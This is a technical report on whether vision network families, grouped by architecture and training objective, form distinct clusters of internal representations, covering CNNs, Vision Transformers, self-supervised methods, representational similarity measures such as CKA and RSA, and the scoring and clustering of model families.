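# Whether Vision Model Families Form Distinct Representational Clusters, and What That Would Show

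## The question and the models it concerns

A vision network is a neural network that takes in an image and computes, layer by layer, a set of numbers from which a simple final step can produce a label or some other answer. Its designers make two main choices: the architecture, which is the fixed wiring of the layers, and the training objective, which is the quantity that training optimises. For most of the 2010s, the usual choice was a convolutional neural network (CNN) trained on human labels. The Transformer, a design from language processing, is now a serious alternative to the CNN, and self-supervised training, in which the task comes from the images themselves, is a serious alternative to human labels. Networks of all these types can classify photographs well, but it is less clear whether their internals are similar. This report asks whether architecture and objective affect those internals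 strongly enough that models group by family, where a family is a set of models that share both choices.

Suppose three networks learn from the same photographs: a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer CNN) trained with labels, another ResNet-50 trained without labels by a method called DINO, and a small Vision Transformer also trained by DINO. The two ResNets should end up most alike if architecture matters more than the training objective, and the two DINO models should if the objective matters more. Published surveys differ on which factor has more influence.

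The two DINO models in this example come from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which applied DINO to both architectures. The Transformer was chosen to be close to the ResNet-50 in size (21 million parameters against 23 million) and in accuracy after training with labels (79.8% against 79.3%). Caron and colleagues then froze each DINO network and tested its features. A linear classifier trained on the features reached 75.3% with the ResNet and 77.0% with the Transformer. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a vote among the most similar training images, reached 67.5% with the ResNet and 74.5% with the Transformer. Distances between images were thus nearly as informative as a trained classifier in the Transformer, but much less so in the ResNet. Caron and colleagues saw this only when they combined DINO with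 a Transformer, so the same objective can affect two architectures differently. But accuracy is not enough to determine which two networks are most alike, because two networks can be equally accurate and still arrange the images quite differently.

To compare the arrangements, researchers record the activations that one layer produces for a set of images. These activations, called a representation, form a matrix with a row for each image and a column for each unit. For 50,000 photographs, the ResNet-50 gives a 50,000 by 2,048 matrix and the small Transformer a 50,000 by 384 matrix. Each row stands for the same photograph in both matrices, but the columns do not correspond, so unit 17 in one network has no counterpart in the other.

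### Convolution, attention and the hybrids

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The weights are the same at every position, so a kernel that responds to vertical edges responds to them anywhere in the image, and when the input shifts, the output shifts with it (translation equivariance). Each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers.

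*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, which stacks such layers in blocks and adds each block's input to its output, $y = F(x) + x$. Each block then has to learn only a correction $F$ to its input, which made networks of up to 152 layers trainable. In a ResNet-50, most kernels that mix neighbouring positions measure 3×3. The grid of positions shrinks in stages to 7×7, while the number of features at each position grows to 2,048.

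The Vision Transformer (ViT) works on pieces of the image. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square patches and turned each into a vector, a token. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. They added a learned position vector to each, and one extra "class token" whose final state serves as a summary of the image. In each self-attention layer the network computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and replaces the token with the weighted sum of the values:

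$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The weights depend on what is in the image, while a convolution kernel is fixed once training ends. Any patch can also draw on any other from the first layer onwards.

A CNN has locality and translation equivariance built into every layer, whereas a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations between patches from data, which is a disadvantage when training data is limited. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on about a million images without strong regularisation, the ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size. With 14 million to 300 million images, the gap closed or reversed.

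Two later designs fall between CNNs and vision transformers. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) keeps self-attention but confines it to windows of 7 by 7 patches, which restores the locality of a CNN and makes computation grow linearly with the number of patches instead of quadratically. In every other layer, the windows shift by about half their width so that information can cross their borders. As the network deepens, it merges each 2 by 2 group of neighbouring patches, so its feature maps shrink through the same sequence of sizes as a ResNet's.

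ConvNeXt is a convolutional network redesigned to resemble a Transformer. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from a ResNet-50 and changed it step by step towards a Swin Transformer, without adding attention. They cut the input into non-overlapping 4×4 patches and enlarged the kernels to 7×7. They applied each of these kernels to a single feature channel, which separates mixing across space from mixing across features, as in a Transformer. They also followed Transformers in widening the middle of each block fourfold, using a smoother activation function (GELU), and using fewer activation and normalisation layers. After these changes, accuracy was 81.4%, slightly above that of the Swin model of the same size.

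### Training with and without labels

In supervised classification, the network outputs a probability for each class, and training raises the probability of the class a human assigned. The loss is low for any arrangement of image representations that lets the final layer separate the classes. It does not directly encourage the network to represent how two dogs of the same breed differ.

Self-supervised methods replace the label with a pretext task, which is used only to learn a good representation. Most of the methods relevant here make two altered "views" of an image by random cropping and colour changes, then train the network to give both views similar outputs. This objective fails on its own because a network can satisfy it perfectly by giving every image the same output. Researchers call that outcome collapse, and the methods differ mainly in how they prevent it.

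Contrastive learning prevents it with counterexamples. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) presented in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, a batch of $N$ images yields $2N$ views. For a pair of views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

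where $z$ is the output for a view, sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ a constant that sets how sharply the loss discriminates. It falls when the two views of one image move together and when views of other images move away. The method works best with many counterexamples, hence with very large batches. MoCo, from He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, gets around this with a queue of outputs from earlier batches. A second copy of the network computes them, and its weights follow those of the first slowly enough that old and new outputs remain comparable.

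DINO trains by self-distillation, without counterexamples. A student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student's past weights. The teacher receives only large crops of an image. The student also receives small crops and must match the teacher's output for a large one, so it has to infer the whole from a part. To prevent collapse, Caron and colleagues subtract a running mean from the teacher's output to keep any one dimension from dominating, then sharpen the output to keep it from becoming uniform.

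SwAV uses online clustering. Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, gave the network a set of learned reference vectors, or prototypes. The method assigns each view to prototypes and trains the network to predict one view's assignment from the other view. It also forces the images of a batch to spread evenly over the prototypes, so they cannot all receive the same assignment. (These are clusters of images inside one model's training, and have nothing to do with clusters of models.)

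Barlow Twins, a 2021 method from Zbontar and colleagues, works by redundancy reduction. It computes a matrix $C$ whose entry $C_{ij}$ measures how feature $i$ in one set of views varies with feature $j$ in the other set. The loss, in the form that *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) gives, is

$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The left-hand sum makes each feature agree across the two views. The right-hand sum pushes different features to vary independently, and a constant output cannot satisfy both.

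The masked autoencoder (MAE), also from 2021, uses masked reconstruction instead of matching views. It hides most of an image's patches and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. The loss does not require the network to represent two crops of a dog similarly. "Self-supervised" therefore covers rather different objectives, and it is not obvious in advance that they should produce one family.

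### Which layer to compare

Most surveys take the representation from the penultimate layer, the one just before the output layer. In a ResNet, this representation is the vector produced by averaging each of the 2,048 features over all positions. A classifier then maps that vector to 1,000 outputs. The outputs would be a poor basis for comparison because a self-supervised model has no class scores.

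Self-supervised models usually end differently. SimCLR and DINO both place a small extra network, the projection head, between the features and the loss, and users discard it after training. Chen and colleagues found that the layer before the head has better features than the head's output. A supervised ResNet's representation is one layer of weights away from its loss, while DINO's is several layers away. Some of the difference between supervised and self-supervised models may come from that distance.

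With ViTs, researchers must also choose between the class token and the average of the patch tokens. Caron and colleagues attached DINO's projection head to the class token. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, averaged the patch tokens because this is closer to the pooling in a CNN. Two studies of the same public ViT can therefore compare different vectors.

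### ImageNet-1k and the public checkpoints

ImageNet-1k contains about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. Most show a single object in a typical view. Supervised models train on the images and labels, and self-supervised models train on the images alone.

Nearly every method above has a published version trained on this set, because ImageNet accuracy was the standard measure for comparing methods. Many developers also release the trained weights, or checkpoints, which makes comparing dozens of models much faster. Training the small DINO Transformer took about three days on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Thirty-five such runs would occupy the same servers for more than three months, while downloading thirty-five checkpoints takes an afternoon.

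There is a scientific reason too. Models trained on different photographs may differ because of the photographs, and a sample restricted to ImageNet-1k removes that explanation. Wu and colleagues restricted their sample for this reason. Their 35 models also show what "family" means in practice:

| Family in Wu and colleagues | Models | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised CNN | 14 | AlexNet, VGG and ResNet in several depths |
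| Supervised ViT | 4 | Small, Base (two patch sizes), Large |
| ConvNeXt | 4 | Tiny to Large |
| Swin | 4 | Tiny to Large |
| Self-supervised CNN | 4 | ResNet-50 with MoCo, DINO, SwAV, Barlow Twins |
| Self-supervised Transformer | 5 | ViT with DINO (two), MoCo (one), MAE (two) |

The researchers chose these family boundaries, giving the two hybrids families of their own but grouping MAE with DINO. Models trained on the same dataset can also differ in how they were trained. Before Liu, Mao and colleagues changed the ResNet-50's architecture, they retrained it using a recipe like those used for Transformers, with 300 passes over the data instead of 90, a different optimiser, and heavier augmentation and regularisation. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. An old ResNet checkpoint and a newer Transformer checkpoint therefore differ in training recipe as well as architecture.

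### Three claims that need separate evidence

Three claims about model families are easy to confuse. The weakest is that, when models are grouped by their known families, those in the same family have more similar representations than those in different families. A stronger claim is that a clustering algorithm given only the similarities, without the family labels, returns groups that match the families. The strongest is that each cluster of models computes differently from the others.

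A vision model's family can be predictable from its representations even if families don't form separate clusters. Height is a fair guide to whether an adult is a man or a woman, but a plot of adult heights typically has a single peak. Similarly, family could reliably shift a model's representations while depth or training recipe shifts them more. A clustering algorithm without labels would then group the models by depth or recipe.

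Clusters also do not establish how the models compute. A representation shows which images a network treats as similar at one layer, but not the steps that led there. Networks that use different operations, such as convolution and self-attention, might still arrange images the same way, while two ResNet-50s, which run exactly the same operations, may arrange them differently because they learned different weights.

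Wu and colleagues make all three claims in one paper. They measure how well similarity scores separate labelled families, cluster the models without labels, and then describe the groups as "species" defined by how they "fundamentally process and organize information". Their measurements bear directly on the first two claims, while the third is an interpretation of them. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) are more guarded, conceding that the expectation that models of one family should cluster together is a human intuition, and that models from different families may converge. This matters because both papers grade similarity measures by how well they separate families, so a measure that correctly showed that two families had converged would get a poor grade.

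## How two representations are compared

A similarity measure takes two representations of the same images and returns a score for how alike they are. The representations can't be compared unit by unit, because the two networks' units do not correspond and often differ in number. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most measures into two groups by how they handle this problem. One group fits a map from one network's units to the other's and scores the fit. The other group compares the relationships among the images in each representation, without matching units.

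*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) describes more than thirty similarity measures. Seven matter most here because Wu and colleagues used them to compare their 35 models. These seven differ mainly in their invariances, the changes to a representation that leave the score unchanged. In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are the two representations. Both have $n$ rows, one per image, and their columns correspond to units, with $p$ in $X$ and $q$ in $Y$. Every column has mean zero.

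### Comparing the relations among images

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008. The researcher computes a dissimilarity $d$ between every two images in the first network, does the same in the second, and correlates the two lists:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \underset{i<j}{\text{corr}}\big(d(x_i,x_j),\; d(y_i,y_j)\big)$$

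where $x_i$ is the row for image $i$. With 50,000 images, each list has about 1.25 billion entries. Both $d$ and the correlation are open choices, so "RSA" covers several computations. Wu and colleagues set $d$ to one minus the Pearson correlation between two images' activations, and compare the lists by Pearson correlation. In their 2025 paper, they compared the lists by Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks.

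These choices affect which transformations leave the score unchanged. If $d$ is Euclidean distance, rotating a representation has no effect on the score, because a rotation preserves all distances. Klabunde and colleagues correctly list the correlation-based version as lacking this invariance, although Wu and colleagues, who use that version, say it has it. The Pearson correlation between two images subtracts each image's average over the units, and that average depends on how the axes are oriented. An image with the code (1, 1) becomes (0, 0) after the subtraction, so its correlations are undefined. After a 45-degree rotation, the code is (1.41, 0) and its correlations are defined. In a layer with hundreds of units, the effect of rotation is probably small, since the subtraction removes only one direction.

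Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the dot product of every image with every other image in the first network, and $YY^\top$ holds the same for the second. CKA is the cosine between these two matrices, treated as long vectors:

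$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The right-hand form is much cheaper. For a ResNet-50 and a small ViT, it needs no matrix larger than 2,048 by 2,048, while the left-hand form needs two that are 50,000 by 50,000. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either representation leaves it unchanged, but stretching one direction more than the others generally changes it.

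RSA and CKA look different, but Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that one version of RSA is exactly linear CKA. Write $K$ for $XX^\top$. The squared distance between two images is then

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

Centering $D$ makes every row and column sum to zero. The term $K_{ii}$ is constant along a row and $K_{jj}$ is constant down a column, so centering removes both and leaves $-2$ times the centered $K$. The second network's matrix has the same factor, which cancels in the cosine. RSA is therefore the same as linear CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances, centers them, and compares them by cosine.

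Typical RSA skips the centering, so its values differ from those of CKA. Distances are never negative, so two uncentered distance matrices always look somewhat alike. Williams gives an example with three images in two dimensions where CKA is 0 and uncentered RSA is about 1/3. The proof also does not cover Spearman correlation, though that may matter little in practice. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of brain responses to scenes, computed agreement between people in each brain region. The results correlated at 0.99 between the Pearson and Spearman versions of RSA, and at 0.91 between RSA and CKA.

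### Fitting a map between units

The strictest map pairs units off. If two networks have the same width, one can search for the reordering of units that lines them up best. But 2,048 ResNet units and 384 ViT units cannot pair off one to one. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, solved this by letting units match in fractions. They scale every unit to unit length, so that $x_i^\top y_j$ (here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are columns) is the correlation between unit $i$ of one network and unit $j$ of the other. The score is

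$$s(X,Y) = \max_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, x_i^\top y_j \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{p}, \;\; \sum_i P_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{q}$$

Khosla and Williams compare this to shipping goods. Each of $p$ warehouses holds $1/p$ of the stock, each of $q$ others needs $1/q$ of it, and $P$ is the best shipping plan. In the ResNet–ViT case, each ViT unit receives as much stock as 5.3 ResNet units hold. When the widths are equal, the best plan pairs units one to one, and the score is the average correlation between paired units.

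Soft matching has to use every unit's full share, which avoids a problem with an older method, semi-matching. Semi-matching pairs each unit in $X$ with its best partner in $Y$, even if other units already have that partner, so very wide networks look similar to everything. Khosla and Williams built two three-unit networks that have nothing in common, plus a six-unit network in which every unit of both has a perfect partner. Semi-matching gives each small network a score of 1 with the large one, whereas soft matching gives 0.5.

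Procrustes alignment allows any rotation or reflection $Q$:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|X - YQ\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The right-hand form also works for unequal widths. Researchers usually scale both matrices to $\|\cdot\|_F = 1$ beforehand, which removes differences in overall size. A rotation can mix units, so an aligned unit may be a blend of many original ones, but it preserves every distance between images. Wu and colleagues fill out the narrower representation with columns of zeros, find the best rotation, and report the average correlation between aligned units.

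Linear predictivity places no constraint on the map. It predicts each unit of $Y$ as a weighted sum of the units of $X$, with whatever weights fit best:

$$\min_{B} \|Y - XB\|_F^2$$

The score is the average correlation between predicted and actual activations. It depends on which network is used to predict the other, since a network with rich features may predict one with poorer features better than the poorer one predicts it.

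Every reordering of units is also a rotation or reflection, and every rotation or reflection is also a linear map. For two networks of equal width, the fit therefore can't get worse from matching to Procrustes to linear predictivity, at least on the images used for fitting. This makes a high soft-matching score stronger evidence of sameness than an equally high linear predictivity score. The extra freedom also makes overfitting easier, so Wu and colleagues score all three measures by five-fold cross-validation, fitting the map on four fifths of the images and testing it on the rest. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) found that looser measures need more images before their values settle, and the value of one measure was still rising at 10,000 images.

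### Canonical correlations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) fits a linear map on both sides. It looks for a weighted sum of $X$'s units and a weighted sum of $Y$'s units that correlate as strongly as possible across the images. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the one before, and continues until the narrower network runs out of dimensions:

$$\rho_i = \max_{a_i,\,b_i} \text{corr}(Xa_i,\, Yb_i)$$

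The simplest score is the average of the $\rho_i$. Applying an invertible linear map to either network's representation doesn't change this average, because the weights can undo the map. This means that a direction with almost no variance, which may be noise, counts as much as the direction with the most variance.

Two variants try to correct that. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only the leading principal components of each representation, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance, and averages the canonical correlations between what remains. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) weights the correlations instead:

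$$\text{PWCCA}(X,Y) = \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j |\langle Xa_i,\, x_j\rangle|$$

where $x_j$ is unit $j$ of $X$ and the weights sum to one. Directions that resemble the network's actual units count for more. The weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score.

### Four images and two altered copies

To see how these measures give different results, suppose a layer has two units and four images have the codes (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square.

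Make a copy in which the first axis is three times as long, so the codes become (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Linear predictivity is 1, because dividing the first unit by three recovers the original exactly. For CKA, $X^\top X$ has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, $Y^\top Y$ has 36 and 4, $Y^\top X$ has 12 and 4, and all the other entries are zero. So

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{12^2 + 4^2}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{36^2+4^2}} = \frac{160}{204.9} \approx 0.78$$

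Rotating the original square by 45 degrees instead keeps all distances between images the same, so CKA is 1. But each new unit is an equal mixture of the two old ones, and the best correlation between an old unit and a new one is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Stretched copy | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching (correlation score) | Reordering units, rescaling any unit | 1.00 | 0.71 |
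| Procrustes (cosine after alignment) | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Linear predictivity | Any invertible linear map of the predicting network | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RSA (squared distances, Pearson) | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling; other linear maps if the same components survive | 1.00 | 1.00 |
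| PWCCA | Uniform scaling | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(PWCCA's weights can change under rotation, but here every canonical correlation is 1, so the weights make no difference.)

Small choices within a measure also change the score. RSA gives 0.59 for the stretched copy when it compares the distances by Pearson correlation, 0.91 when it uses an uncentered cosine, and 0.78 after centering, the same as CKA. Procrustes gives 0.89 as a cosine, but Wu and colleagues' version, which averages the correlations of aligned units, gives 1.00 because a correlation ignores the scale of each unit. Their version falls to 0.89 when the threefold stretch is along the diagonal of the square. If the first axis were ten times as long, it would hold just over 99% of the variance, and SVCCA would discard the second axis of the copy and still return 1.

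Two representations are similar only relative to the changes a measure ignores. Whether the stretched square is the same representation as the original depends on whether stretching counts as a difference. A claim such as "CNNs and Transformers learn similar representations" is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure. The same is true of claims about trends, because a rise in one similarity score does not imply convergence in every aspect of the geometry, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out.

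### Which changes should a measure ignore?

The argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo them. If that layer multiplies its input by weights $W$, replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ gives exactly the same output. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to such maps even if the finished network is not, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most variance. Networks trained from different random starting weights also end up with similar large principal components, so the relative sizes of directions are reproducible, and a measure that ignores them loses information. They therefore recommend ignoring rotations but not stretches.

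Khosla and Williams think that even ignoring rotations goes too far. Many networks apply a ReLU to each unit separately, setting negative values to zero, and this could make the units' own axes special. When they gradually rotated one network's activations away from its original axes, its soft-matching score with another network fell steadily. The score should have stayed flat if the axes were arbitrary. This happened for two ResNet-20s with different starting weights, for a ResNet-20 and a VGG-16, and for networks trained on different datasets. Individual units are therefore reproducible to some degree, at least in convolutional networks. I expect the argument to be weaker for a ViT's final representation, which comes from a normalisation layer rather than a ReLU.

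### High-variance directions, probe images and sample size

CKA depends heavily on the directions with the most variance. Kornblith and colleagues showed this by rewriting it in terms of principal components:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\, \mu_j \,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the principal directions of the two representations across the images, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are their variances (up to a constant). Suppose two networks share one direction with variance 100, and each has 99 further directions with variance 1 that are uncorrelated with the other network's. CKA is $10{,}000/10{,}099$, or 0.99, although about half of each network's variance is unshared. The average squared canonical correlation, which weights all directions equally, is 0.01.

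Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. In the 64-unit penultimate layer, the networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions. A high CKA between classifiers may therefore mostly reflect that both separate the same classes, and high-variance features can be a poor guide to what a network computes.

All of these measures also depend on the probe images, the images used for the comparison. If the probes in the example above were only (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first unit would be constant, centering would remove it, and the stretched copy would have a CKA of 1 with the original. Similarly, photographs that do not vary in some respect cannot show how two networks differ in representing it. Wu and colleagues guard against this by repeating their analysis on three other image sets.

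The number of images matters as well as their content. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer has at least as many units as there are images, a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score for every full-rank representation, because such a map can turn any one of them into any other. They also trained ten copies of a ten-layer CNN from different starting weights and used each measure to find a layer's counterpart in another copy. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 15.1% at best for SVCCA, and 11.1% for PWCCA. Every measure did reasonably well on Transformers, whose layers all have the same width, so the CNN's very wide layers probably contributed to the other measures' poor results.

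CKA is better behaved, but the standard estimate of it is too high when units are many and images few. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that CKA between unrelated random representations can approach 1 when units far outnumber images. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so in both networks each image resembles only itself. The two similarity matrices then both look like the identity matrix, and so look like each other. For independent random units of equal variance, the expected score is roughly

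$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{p+n}\cdot\frac{q}{q+n}}$$

With 2,048 and 384 units, that is 0.77 for 200 images, 0.43 for 1,000 and 0.02 for 50,000. Real representations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the inflation should be smaller. It is minor in surveys that use all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and penultimate layers of at most a few thousand units, but serious in comparisons based on a few hundred images.

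A debiased version of CKA removes most of this error, and Klabunde and colleagues stress using it when there are fewer images than units. Researchers can check it by shuffling the pairing of images between the two networks, which should bring the score to about zero. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which used 25,000 images and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units, debiased CKA after shuffling was at most 0.00054. CKA can also be too low when researchers record only some of the units, as in brain recordings. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the usual corrections account for the limited sample of images but not of units. Comparisons between artificial networks avoid this problem if they use every unit in the layer.

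### Which measures track behaviour

Since the mathematics does not determine which changes to ignore, researchers have looked for an outside standard, such as behaviour. If two networks make different decisions, their representations should score as different on a good measure. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, tested this on 19 vision models, including some with random, untrained weights. For each of 20 datasets, they trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and recorded its decisions on held-out images. They compared the models' decisions in several ways, such as which images they got right and which classes they confused, and checked whether pairs of models that behaved alike also had similar representations.

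| Measure | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The measures that preserve distances among images did best. Bo and colleagues attribute linear predictivity's poor performance to its flexibility, noting that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones well. The representational measures also agreed with one another much less than the behavioural measures did, with an average correlation of 0.58 compared with 0.85.

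I take this as decent evidence against relying on linear predictivity or CCA alone, but there are two reasons not to read the table as a general ranking. First, the top three measures also best separated trained from untrained models, and behaviour separated them too. Some of the correlation may come from that easy contrast, and it could be weaker among trained models only. Second, the behaviour came from a linear classifier on the same layer. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that CKA can be understood as the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two representations, so its success here is partly due to how it is defined. That can't fully explain the result, since they showed the same for CCA, which came last. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that another kind of readout, such as one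 that uses only a few units, could change the results.

No single measure has performed best across broader benchmarks either. *ReSi* (2024) introduced a benchmark that now covers 14 architectures, each trained ten times on seven datasets of images, text or graphs. Part of it tests whether pairs of models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their outputs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) compared its own measures with 24 existing ones on this benchmark, and reports that the performance of similarity measures depends heavily on the task. These tests compare the 45 possible pairs among ten models, so a good result shows that a measure can detect fairly small differences, but not that it can detect differences between families.

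Behaviour may be the wrong standard for a question about families. In Bo and colleagues' data, even the best behavioural comparison barely distinguished CNNs from Transformers. Similarity within groups exceeded similarity between groups by only 0.61 standard deviations. With soft matching the gap was 1.61, the largest of any representational measure. Procrustes or CKA would therefore suit someone predicting what a network will do, but soft matching might be better for detecting differences in architecture, so the choice of measure could change the conclusions about the same models.

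## From pairwise similarities to clusters

Applying one similarity measure to every pair of models gives a table with a row and a column for each model. Wu and colleagues' 35 models form 595 distinct pairs. The two models come from the same family in 125 of these pairs and from different families in the other 470.

Researchers either measure how much more similar models are within known families than between them (separability) or have an algorithm group the models without using the family labels.

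### Scoring known families

Wu and colleagues score two families at a time. Let $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ be the mean and standard deviation of the similarities within families, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ the same for similarities between them. Two of the scores are

$$d' = \frac{\mu_w - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_b^2)}}, \qquad \text{CR} = \frac{\mu_w - \mu_b}{\mu_w + \mu_b}$$

D-prime ($d'$), which comes from signal detection theory, divides the gap between the two means by the typical spread. The contrastive ratio (CR) divides this gap by the sum of the means and does not account for the spread.

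The silhouette score works model by model, with distances instead of similarities. For model $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the rest of its own family and $b(i)$ its average distance to the other family. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

and the overall score is the average over models. A value near 1 means that models sit well inside their own families, and a negative value means that they are closer to the other one. In their 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues also used ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen within-family pair is more similar than a randomly chosen between-family pair. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

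Suppose the within-family mean is 0.80, the between-family mean is 0.60, and both standard deviations are 0.05. Then $d'$ is 0.20/0.05, or 4, and the contrastive ratio is 0.20/1.40, or about 0.14. The table shows how the scores respond to two changes. (The silhouette column uses one minus similarity as the distance and treats every model as average, and the ROC-AUC column assumes normal distributions.)

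| Case | $d'$ | Contrastive ratio | Silhouette | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means 0.80 and 0.60, spread 0.05 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Same means, spread 0.10 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Means 0.95 and 0.75, spread 0.05 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.998 |

Doubling the spread halves $d'$ but does not change the contrastive ratio. Raising every similarity by 0.15 lowers the contrastive ratio and raises the silhouette, while $d'$ stays the same. Some similarity measures give high values to almost every pair of trained networks. Compared with other measures, they can do better on one separability score and worse on another just because their values are higher overall.

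Averaging can also hide a family whose models are hardly more similar to one another than to outsiders. Wu and colleagues compute $d'$ from each family's side and report the mean. Suppose a tight family has an internal similarity of 0.90, a loose one has 0.62, the similarity between them is 0.60, and every spread is 0.05. Then $d'$ is 6 from the tight family's side and 0.4 from the loose family's side. The average is 3.2, which is above the value of 2 that Wu and colleagues describe as the conventional mark of strong discrimination.

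Families look less separated when they are all pooled than when separation is averaged over pairs of families. In the 2025 paper, RSA had an average $d'$ of 3.95 but a pooled ROC-AUC of 0.93, which would correspond to a $d'$ of only about 2 if both distributions were normal with equal spread. A likely reason is that some families are looser than others, so some pairs of models within a loose family are less alike than some pairs from two neighbouring families.

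These scores are also noisy because the families are small. A family of four models has six pairwise similarities, and each model is in three of them, so one unusual checkpoint can shift half of the values.

### Grouping models without labels

Hierarchical clustering usually works from the bottom up. The algorithm starts with each model in its own group, merges the two closest groups, and repeats until one group remains. The merges form a tree, or dendrogram, in which the height of each join is the distance between the two groups merged there. Cutting the tree at a given height splits it into branches, which are the clusters, and a lower cut gives more clusters.

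The similarity table gives distances between models, but the algorithm also requires distances between groups. The rule for calculating these is called the linkage, and according to *Revisiting Agglomerative Clustering* (2020), the choice of linkage defines the method. Single linkage uses the distance between the two closest members, complete linkage the distance between the two farthest, and average linkage the mean over all pairs with one member in each group. Wu and colleagues used average linkage for their individual measures.

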